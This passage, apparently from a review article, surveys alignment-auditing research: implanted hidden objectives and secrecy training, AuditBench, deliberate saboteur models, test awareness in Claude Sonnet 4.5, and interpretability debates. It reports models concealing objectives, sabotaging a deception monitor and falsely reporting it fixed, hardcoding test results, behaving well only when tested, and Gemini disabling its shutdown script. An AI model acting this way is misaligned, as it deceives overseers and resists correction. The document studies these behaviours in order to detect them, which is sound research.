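A model could learn 47 separate habits this way without acquiring any general tendency to please reward models. The team used the five remaining biases to check. For each one, they calculated

exploitation rate = answers that apply the bias ÷ answers in which it could apply

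If 50 answers contain a recipe and 20 of those recipes include chocolate, the rate is 40%. For the five held-out biases, the rate hardly changed after the model read the documents. It rose substantially during the second stage, even though that stage never rewarded or demonstrated those biases. One of the five was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

Another test used biases that appeared nowhere in the training. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as a liking for blocks of code. It then answered a question about a different article. The trained model applied the new bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The original Haiku showed almost no such difference. This is good evidence for a general objective, which the team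 calls reward-model sycophancy. A model trained without the documents, but with the rest of the training, showed much less of this behavior.

At first, the model sometimes admitted its objective when asked to explain itself. The team therefore added a bias under which reward models give very low scores to answers that acknowledge flaws in RLHF. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model to resist prompts designed to extract a confession.

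### Four teams investigate the model

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams that knew nothing about its objective or special training. The teams first looked for anything concerning. The organizers planned to ask them afterward why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem, and which other behaviors had the same cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the verse to known biases of reward models and name more than 90% of those biases.

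Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The samples included 4.5 million text sequences, of which one in 10,000 came from the fictional documents. The fourth team could only prompt the model.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
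| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No discovery | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1, a single researcher, ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher then looked through the sparse autoencoder features that were active on the full stop at the end. They inspected almost 200 features before finding one whose most strongly activating training texts included the fictional documents. They would have found this feature much sooner if they had looked at the word "behaviors" instead.

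Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its odd habits, such as ending an answer with a movie recommendation. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly turned to one of these habits, then examined features with similar directions. One of those led them to a mistake in the training data, where the organizers had left tags for a hidden scratchpad in 44 of about 70,000 examples. The team used the tag to *prefill* answers, writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting it continue. This exposed more habits. When they put the habits they had found into one prompt, the eighth most active feature was the one for reward-model biases.

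Team 3 also used prefilling, starting the model's answer with a note about what it should remember not to mention and sampling hundreds of continuations. Some of these mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when another search turned up the documents. They had noticed two invented people in a training example, and one of the names, Carlos Mendoza, also appeared in a fictional document. The language model that wrote the documents tended to reuse names, so this route would probably not exist in a real audit. Marks and colleagues believe the team would have succeeded without it.

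Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but never found the cause. Without the training data, the team could not rule out that the developers had directly trained each odd behavior. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors. The organizers think the task was possible with prompts alone, because a model that has mentioned the Oxford study will describe the biases if asked about the study.

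The times are weak evidence of which method is best. The organizers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders. On the first morning, a member of that team in New York found the documents before most of the California members were awake, so the organizers made that researcher a separate team. The remaining members, who also had sparse autoencoders, took almost twice as long as the team without sparse autoencoders.

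Access to training data made a clearer difference. Team 3 had the weights but, like Team 4, used the model only through prompts, and it succeeded where Team 4 failed. This comparison is suggestive at best because the teams also differed in size and experience. But all three successful teams solved the game by finding documents that described what the model had learned, and none of them traced a circuit.

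### Features compared with a text search

Team 1's discovery looked like a success for interpretability because the team had seemingly used a feature inside the model to uncover knowledge that the model concealed. After the game, Marks and colleagues tested a simpler explanation with *semantic search*, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query. They used a small, separate model to compare Team 1's sentence with the training data, and one of the fictional documents ranked 20th.

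An auditor could therefore have found the documents quickly without looking inside the model. The search's success also weakens the claim that the feature revealed hidden knowledge. The search never used the audited model, so the feature, like the search, may only have been responding to text about how AI systems behave.

Features did better than the search when the query gave no hint about AI. The search usually failed when the researchers entered an example of the behavior, such as a conversation in which the assistant puts chocolate in an unsuitable recipe. Such a conversation has little in common with an article about errors in reward models. The feature for reward-model biases was still active in some of these examples, which suggests that the model connected the behavior to those biases.

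The researchers also looked at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Of the autoencoder's million features, 83 were active there in more than 90 of 100 ordinary conversations, and two of the 83 represented reward-model biases. An auditor who had no idea what the model was hiding could read through 83 features in a day. However, the researchers already knew what it was hiding, and they thought of the method only after noticing that one of the features was often active at that token.

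In a third approach, the researchers changed each feature's activation and measured the effect on the probability of an odd answer. This comes closer to a causal explanation, and it ranked the relevant features highly. But it worked best with very large changes, and strengthening some features for a bias *reduced* the behavior, so the researchers had to ignore the direction of the effect to find the right features. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle add value to an audit, but that they would need more blind games to know whether it does in practice.

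The researchers also measured how often other methods made the model reveal its secret. Prefilled answers worked fairly well, even though the secrecy training had included them. With one of Team 3's prefills, 11% of answers mentioned RLHF or reward models, and 16% described specific behaviors the model had learned. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation as well, the simulated user revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of conversations. When prompts described the assistant in the third person, without any chat format, 11.4% of completions revealed such information. Adding random noise to the activations never raised the rate above 1%.

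### A copy that resisted these attacks

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, published by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues in December 2025, recreated the model with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known problem. The replication used the same fictional documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting model also exploited the five held-out biases. A version trained only to imitate good examples generalized less well.

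After secrecy training, the copy almost never revealed what it was trained to hide. An automated attacker failed even when it could prefill answers and was given the biases it was asking about. The user-side and third-person prompts that had worked on the original model also failed. Methods that depend on a model revealing hidden information may therefore stop working as secrecy training improves.

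The team found a feature related to the objective. They used an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama that, unlike the auditing teams' autoencoders, had not been trained on the fictional documents. One of the 20 features most active at the assistant token was active when the model inserted a country's population, recommended a movie or urged the user to vote, and also on the documents about biases.

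In ordinary Llama, however, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry, technology and other technical topics, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have passed over it. The team did not run an auditing game, so they do not know whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't already know the objective.

### Automated auditors

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) introduced three AI agents that can repeat such tasks many times. The first uses chat, data analysis and interpretability tools to investigate a model. The second writes tests for a behavior a researcher describes, and the third holds hundreds of conversations to look for concerning behavior.

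The investigator solved the original auditing game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early guess. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

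In 88% of runs, the test-writing agent produced a test that could distinguish models with the behavior from those without it. The conversational agent found seven of the ten behaviors that researchers had trained into test models, but a person still had to read the many transcripts it marked as possibly concerning.

One game with one model also cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. The behaviors include deferring to users who are wrong, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes a test by hardcoding the expected results.

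The team trained four models on each behavior, two with example conversations and two with documents describing it. Within each pair, one model received milder secrecy training, in which it imitated answers that revealed nothing. The other received a stronger version that added examples of confessions to avoid. Before any secrecy training, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations. After the stronger secrecy training, both rates were at most about 2%.

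The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most setups it had one other tool. After each investigation, it submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behavior. The team ran 16 audits per target model in each of 13 setups, more than 11,000 in total.

When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, the basic agent succeeded about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this to more than 50%. A revised version of the paper gives these figures:

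| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and prefilling, user-side sampling or plain text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioral auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and assisted user-side sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

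The three successful setups are all black-box. They use the same techniques as the second row, except that another language model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns all the results. The improvement came mostly from models that had learned their behavior from documents. On the ones with milder secrecy training, assisted text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time. This may be because a model trained on documents about its own behavior tends to write more of them.

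Chat alone was enough to find behaviors that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, but it often missed behaviors that need a particular trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the simulated users often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behavior in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

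An audit may fail because the model doesn't clearly show the behavior it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the benchmark's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, and only seven showed their intended behavior clearly enough to pass. The main results come from the Llama models, which all showed their intended behavior more often than ordinary Llama did, though some much more strongly than others.

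### When white-box tools help

The five white-box tools in AuditBench were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. How much the tools helped depended on how the target model had learned its behavior and how it had been trained to conceal it. For models that were trained on documents and then given the milder secrecy training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training, they changed the rate by less than one point. With stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

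Sparse autoencoders helped greatly in one case. A model trained on documents expressed skepticism about AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The basic agent found this in one of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those topics and succeeded eight times. But on the same model, the agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, 15 times with assisted prefilling and 15 times with text completion.

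Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful white-box tools overall, while autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. The oracles' modest success may not hold elsewhere, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which oracles gave interpretability agents no clear advantage.

Anthropic's earlier agent had depended on interpretability to solve the original game. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier agent could use features to find training documents that pointed to the hidden objective. The AuditBench agent had no training data to search, so it had to infer the behavior from the features themselves.

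A white-box tool can also appear to help when it only draws out information that better questions would have revealed. *Pando* (2026) tests for this with models that follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car. An agent sees ten of a model's decisions and has to predict others. When the models explained their rules truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. White-box methods helped only when they singled out the features that mattered for the decision.

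### Good evidence that agents do not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by asking a language model whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Several tools did well on this test but did not improve the audits. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and offer three explanations.

Agents often underuse tools or use them badly. The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. When it could prefill answers, it often chose an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling. This explains why the assisted versions did so much better with the same basic techniques.

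Some tools also mislead the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to problems it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's transcripts were misleading in a similar way because Petri mostly looks for sabotage and self-preservation. Agents that read its summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as the basic agent, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up on issues Petri had flagged. As a result, they missed some behaviors that ordinary conversation would have revealed.

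Finally, an agent can see the right evidence without thinking of the right explanation. In the model that hardcodes test results, the autoencoder found features for the input and output format of programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the solutions worked. The same problem occurred without interpretability when Petri's summaries quite directly described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

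Haiku 4.5 is not among the strongest models of late 2026, so a better agent might close some of this gap. But even when a tool produces a relevant feature, someone still has to recognize what the feature means and test it.

### Catching deliberate saboteurs

The models in these games mostly had odd or mildly harmful behaviors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's standard audit would detect a model that was trying to damage the company. The researchers made three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To create the training data, they instructed the model to sabotage tasks at Anthropic, then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the resulting data. They also trained one saboteur on documents describing its behavior and motives.

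The team did not train the saboteurs to hide. When a user asked one of them to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception, it emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem. The saboteurs behaved like this much more often on Anthropic's own work than elsewhere.

An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each of the three saboteurs and with two harmless models. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

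The automated auditor by itself flagged only the most blatant saboteur. It had usually noticed sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarized and averaged thousands of them. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behavior. As in AuditBench, the system had produced the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

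The harmless models misbehaved more often than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. Average scores alone would have distinguished the saboteurs from the released version of Sonnet 4.5. But all three saboteurs sometimes committed obvious sabotage, which made them easier to catch. A model would be much harder to catch if it only made its work slightly worse, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever it recognized a test.

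The success of this behavioral audit depended on realistic tasks and careful reading, and Treutlein and colleagues do not attribute any of it to features or circuits.

### How realistic implanted objectives are

Researchers planted the objectives in all these exercises, which makes it possible to score an audit. But a real objective might develop gradually from many parts of a model's training, with no document describing it. Marks and colleagues consider this a major limitation of their game. The fictional documents gave auditors something to find, and probably also made the relevant features clearer and the model more likely to talk about its objective.

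Even without the documents, the training itself can leave obvious traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics. They had trained false facts into 20 of these themselves, and the other 13 came from other researchers. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and calculated

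trace = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before

at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into words, the words often revealed the training topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they included "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text similar to its training data. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

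Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent the topic all the time because every training example is about it. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior less well.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested more directly whether realistic training makes a behavior harder to find. They gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk, adjusting them so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data of a normal training stage instead of adding it afterwards.

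The models from this method were usually among the hardest to interpret. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk in 10.8% of cases, compared with 41.1% on average across the training methods. The average was also low, at 16.3%, for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. But mixing in unrelated data did not reliably have the effect that Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

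The best results in the study also came from comparing the model with an earlier version, and an auditor of a new commercial model may not have a suitable one. The models had only about a billion parameters, so results might differ for larger models with more serious behaviors.

These findings suggest that implanted behaviors are often too easy to find, but some artificial features of the tests have the opposite effect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, and that the damage can make a behavior *harder* to read from its activations. Across 19 of the small models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the weights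 before and after training:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

A *q* of 1 keeps the full effect of the training, and a smaller *q* moves the model back towards normal. A test model can be unrealistic in ways that help or hinder an auditor, and the net effect may differ between tools.

Secrecy training is another artificial obstacle. Marks and colleagues trained their model to resist questions about its objective, and a model that picked up a bad objective by accident might not resist them. But a more capable model might hide its objective better than any of these test models do.

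Test models also tend to be less consistent than commercial ones. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) compared answers to repeated questions and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave an average of about 1.06 different positions per question, while the fine-tuned test models contradicted themselves far more. Contradictions can alert an auditor that something is wrong, but they can also make it hard to tell a hidden objective from general confusion, as the automated auditor found in the saboteur experiment.

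These success rates may therefore not hold for real models, and the best tool in a benchmark may not be the best in practice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether the benefits of interpretability tools carry over from implanted behaviors to natural ones. The failures seem somewhat more informative than the successes, at least where the test was easier than a real audit would be. If a tool cannot find a behavior that researchers recently trained into a model using narrow data, there is little reason to trust it to find one that developed gradually.

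Some direct evidence comes from real models. Anthropic used its conversational agent in the audit of Claude 4, and the agent found behaviors that nobody had implanted for a test, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss". But nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model, so we can't tell what share of them the agent missed.

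## Whether the researchers' skills carried over

Auditing games compare tools and kinds of access. They do not show whether auditors do better if they have previously reverse-engineered a circuit in GPT-2 small, although the toy studies were partly meant to train researchers.

The researchers' skills carried over to different degrees. Tools such as patching and ablation worked on refusal and sycophancy with few changes, and the idea that a model represents a property along a direction carried over even better. Standards of evidence carried over less consistently. Marks and colleagues checked whether a plain text search could match what their features had found, but Yu and colleagues did not report whether their small refusal circuit still answered harmless requests. The habit of looking for a small circuit has been the least useful, because the refusal circuits found so far either have too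 many parts to study one by one or explain only a narrow set of prompts.

### The step that toy tasks left out

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in 2023 that toy tasks gave researchers practice at the wrong part of explaining a network. Researchers have to form a hypothesis about the network's mechanism and then test it. Casper thought forming the hypothesis was the hard part, comparable to writing a program from only a description of what it should do. Toy tasks hardly required that step, because a person can easily think of a procedure for copying the right name.

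Casper thought this would stop being true on any problem that mattered. People train neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, so serious failures in advanced systems are unlikely to come from mechanisms that a person can guess. Researchers had also generated their hypotheses by hand, which took a great deal of expert labor and would not scale to large models even if the guesses were good. He concluded that automating hypothesis generation was the only mechanistic interpretability work that the AI safety community should prioritize.

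Modular addition is a partial counterexample. It is easy to program, but few people would have guessed that the network places numbers on circles. Nanda and his colleagues had to discover this from the weights and activations. Casper himself praised their study as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt.

He also objected that papers did not explain why researchers had chosen one behavior over another, so readers could not tell how many messier ones they had passed over. Even the name-copying task was narrower than it sounded. Casper gave GPT-2 small a story in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. The rule proposed by Wang and colleagues removes every repeated name, which leaves Alice. The model correctly answered "Charlie", so it must have some other way of finding an indirect object.

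Some circuits might also have been created by the search itself. Earlier research had shown that deleting the right weights can make a network good at a task without any other training. A subnetwork that performs a task in isolation may therefore not be what the full network uses. The refusal circuits that later studies found with learned masks have this problem.

Casper wanted less exploratory work, though not an end to it, and he wanted benchmarks that measured whether an explanation helped someone predict or control a model's behavior, or replace the model with a simpler program. He also set two challenges, one with a small image classifier and one with a one-layer transformer, in which others had to work out the rule he had used to label the model's training data. The people explaining the models therefore did not choose the task.

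One commenter thought that full automation was too strict a requirement and that it would be enough for human labor to grow much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size.

Later that year, Neel Nanda debated two skeptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). Shlegeris had co-authored the name-copying study. Nanda agreed that the field's results were not yet useful outside it. But he thought that an incomplete explanation could still help, and that findings such as induction heads had ruled out the worst case, in which nothing inside a model makes sense.

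The skeptics answered that a useful explanation has to cover nearly all of a model's performance. Researchers can test an explanation by replacing a component with simple code that does what they think the component does, then measuring how much of the model's performance remains. But on ordinary web text, most of that performance comes from things that weak models also do, such as basic grammar. The skeptics estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that covered 90% could therefore leave out everything that made the stronger model dangerous.

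Nanda's best example fell well short of that. His students had explained 77% of the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small, or 30 to 40% under a stricter version of the explanation. He called the skeptics' point compelling, but replied that GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 mainly in a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right, and that researchers could study those directly. His reply has held up fairly well, since finding the refusal direction was useful even though it accounts for a tiny part of what a chat model does.

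### Google DeepMind's change of course

Two years later, Nanda had moved much closer to the skeptics. He leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that had set out to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. On December 1, 2025, he, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up this goal to work directly on safety problems.

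They still think interpretability researchers "have developed valuable skills, tools, and tastes that transfer well to important problems". In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said these included the ability to work with a model's internals, even when the aim is to change its behavior rather than explain it. They also included experience in finding out why a model did something, and in the many ways such an investigation can go wrong.

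The team doesn't rule out complete reverse-engineering but considers it far out of reach. It thinks networks have some legible structure that drives much of their behavior, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. The field's successes came from the legible structure, and researchers have made little progress on the heuristics.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues also advise against starting with tiny models. They give the example of GPT-2 small, which is so far from current systems that a researcher may explain quirks that exist nowhere else. They say good projects on such models are possible but need a more convincing argument for why the results should matter. They apply the same caution to models with implanted behaviors.

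The team works towards what it calls a North Star rather than a complete explanation. A North Star is a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as detecting a model that is plotting against its developers. Since nobody can test that goal directly yet, the team picks a *proxy task*, which can be measured on today's models and should become easier as the team gets closer to the goal. By default, the team drops a project that shows no promise within about two weeks.

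The team learned this from a mistake. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly by measuring how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few active features. These scores improved, but after six months the team had learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It found out much faster by trying them on actual tasks. The researchers had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. The features were good for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, but simple probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

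Some of the most experienced people in the field spent months optimizing a convenient metric, which is evidence that toy work doesn't teach good standards of evidence by itself. The team also admits to a bias towards complicated and intellectually satisfying methods, and says this bias often leads to poor decisions. So researchers seem to need to unlearn some of the field's tastes.

### Subtracting the awareness of a test

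The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior, and the measured rate fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did, so the tests could no longer show how it would behave elsewhere.

The model could recognize text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to write more realistic tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead. They found a direction for awareness of being tested by contrasting prompts about being in a test with prompts about talking to a real user, much as Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. They then subtracted this direction while the model took the alignment tests.

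The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Anthropic could again learn something from its tests, though the steering only partly removed the problem.

This required neither a circuit nor a sparse autoencoder. Autoencoders did no better, though the DeepMind team had expected them to make it easier to steer an abstract concept like this one. In his talk, Nanda said the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been "basically fucking useless" for this problem.

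The vector could contain something related to misbehavior as well as to tests, in which case subtracting it might cause bad behavior that the model would never show otherwise. Nanda, Engels and colleagues raise this possible confound and doubt that it explains the result, but someone who simply reported the 8% as the model's true rate would have missed it. A newcomer could easily be taught the arithmetic but would lack the experience of having been fooled by interventions, although people can get that experience from many kinds of experimental work.

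### A model that disabled its shutdown script

The second example is an investigation in which the DeepMind team did not examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal, where it ran a command to get each new problem. The setup included a notice that the machine would shut down before the model had finished all the problems, along with the script that would carry out the shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the script, in some cases even when it was asked in the prompt to allow the shutdown.

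Gemini sometimes gave priority to finishing its problems over accepting a shutdown, which could look like a drive for self-preservation. The team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by being told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. The team then changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini complied every time, and the researchers ended their investigation there.

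The method still resembles a circuit study. The team formed a hypothesis, changed the one thing that should matter if the hypothesis was right, and measured the behavior again. The contrast prompts in the name-copying study follow the same logic. But psychologists and software testers also work this way, so the case doesn't show that circuit research is a good way to learn it.

The explanation may not extend to other models. Palisade Research, a group that studies such behavior, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team suspects that models trained for programming treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but could not investigate them because their weights are not public.

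### The argument for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Speaking for himself and not for his team, he defends the goal of understanding networks completely.

Gao compares the practical approach to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger shows what the program is doing at every step, and programmers who switch to one often discover several false assumptions at once. He thinks this matters most when different explanations predict the same outward behavior, as with a model that behaves well only because it is scheming.

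Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works have some idea of which changes in future systems would break it. Knowing only that subtracting a vector helped doesn't let them tell when it will stop helping. He expects many practical methods to fail at some point, and says their users are hoping they will last long enough.

Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks useful feedback. Researchers can replace activations with ones simulated from their written explanations and measure how much worse the model becomes. They can test circuits in a similarly strict way. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so there is plenty of room to improve. He thinks researchers avoid the stricter tests because their results look less impressive on them.

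Replies to the essay questioned whether the goal makes sense. One commenter argued that answering a question about a model with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that might change the answer, and that this takes more detailed knowledge of the whole model than anyone could hold in mind. If Gao would accept answers that are only fairly reliable, the ambitious program starts to look like the practical one. The commenter had become less optimistic partly because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the expected answer, which researchers first found in toy circuits, but still wanted the field to keep funding ambitious work.

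Another reply gave a better reason to keep both approaches. If developers use an internal sign of deception to choose between versions of a model, they will tend to pick a version without the sign, whether or not it still deceives. Someone who understood the mechanism might be able to correct the cause of the deception, and so rely less on the sign. This argument fits the auditing results, in which secrecy training defeated methods that had worked before.

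### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao's evidence that the ambitious program is making progress comes mostly from his own team. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models designed to be easy to analyze. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and the model could not easily spread one concept over many neurons.

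They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level. They replaced the removed parts with their average values over all the training data, which is stricter than averaging over the task's own prompts. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

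The team then interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each:

- To close a string, the model has to use the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head finds the mark with the help of the first and copies the information from the second.
- To track a variable's type, the model decides whether a variable is a set or a string. It first copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates it, then uses the name to look up the type later.
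- To close a list, the model has to tell a flat list from a nested one. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list.

The bracket circuit led to the prediction that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. If the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.1 in a flat list of 10 tokens, which has one opening bracket, and 0.2 in a nested list of 10 tokens, which has two. In a nested list of 40 tokens with two opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05, below even the short flat list's 0.1. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. It is hard to see how anyone would have thought of this error from the task alone, so the result partly answers Casper's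 complaint that toy circuits only confirm what people could have guessed.

In his essay, Gao compares these circuits with the name-copying circuit, whose 26 heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. The new circuits do a task about as complicated with around half a dozen channels and neurons.

But the tasks are again toy tasks, and nobody would otherwise use the models. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to ever match the best ordinary ones, because they are extremely inefficient to train. The team has also not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In addition, the circuits are small because of how the models were trained. They show that a model *can* do these tasks with few parts, but they are little evidence of whether an ordinary chat model refuses or flatters with few parts.

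To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, the team proposes *bridges*, learned maps that translate activations between an existing model and a sparse one trained alongside it. If the translation is accurate, researchers could study the sparse model and apply what they learn to the original. The results are preliminary, and Gao suggests applying bridges to a small part of a model's behavior. In 2023, Casper had also named training networks to be interpretable as a possible way forward, so the two sides partly agree despite their different conclusions.

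### Critics of the detour and of the turn

Some critics thought the DeepMind team had only admitted what others had known for years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems because he doubted it would work. He blamed interpretability's long dominance on a culture that deferred too much to admired researchers.

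His prediction about reverse-engineering has held up so far. It's less clear that the field could have reached the methods that now work without the toy stage. Arditi and Obeso found the refusal direction while patching attention heads in search of a circuit. Others might have found it sooner without that search, since subtracting averages requires no knowledge of circuits, but there is no way to test this.

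Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, offers a more sympathetic version of this criticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025). He wrote that he could not point to a single success story for safety. His example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to correct that year after it became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one found a circuit for the sycophancy.

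If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would spend most of his effort on adversarial testing. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to fail as the stakes rise. The test-awareness problem in Sonnet 4.5, which came to light soon afterwards, is an example of such a failure. It is arguably also the interpretability success story that Potts was missing.

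Other critics complained that the practical turn gives up too much. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that people make major discoveries by asking which work will be useful within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. He thought a generation of safety researchers was aiming only at small reductions in risk, and that some no longer realized a deeper science of intelligence was possible. He later clarified that he mainly meant other parts of the field, and that he considered the DeepMind team's plan more principled than most.

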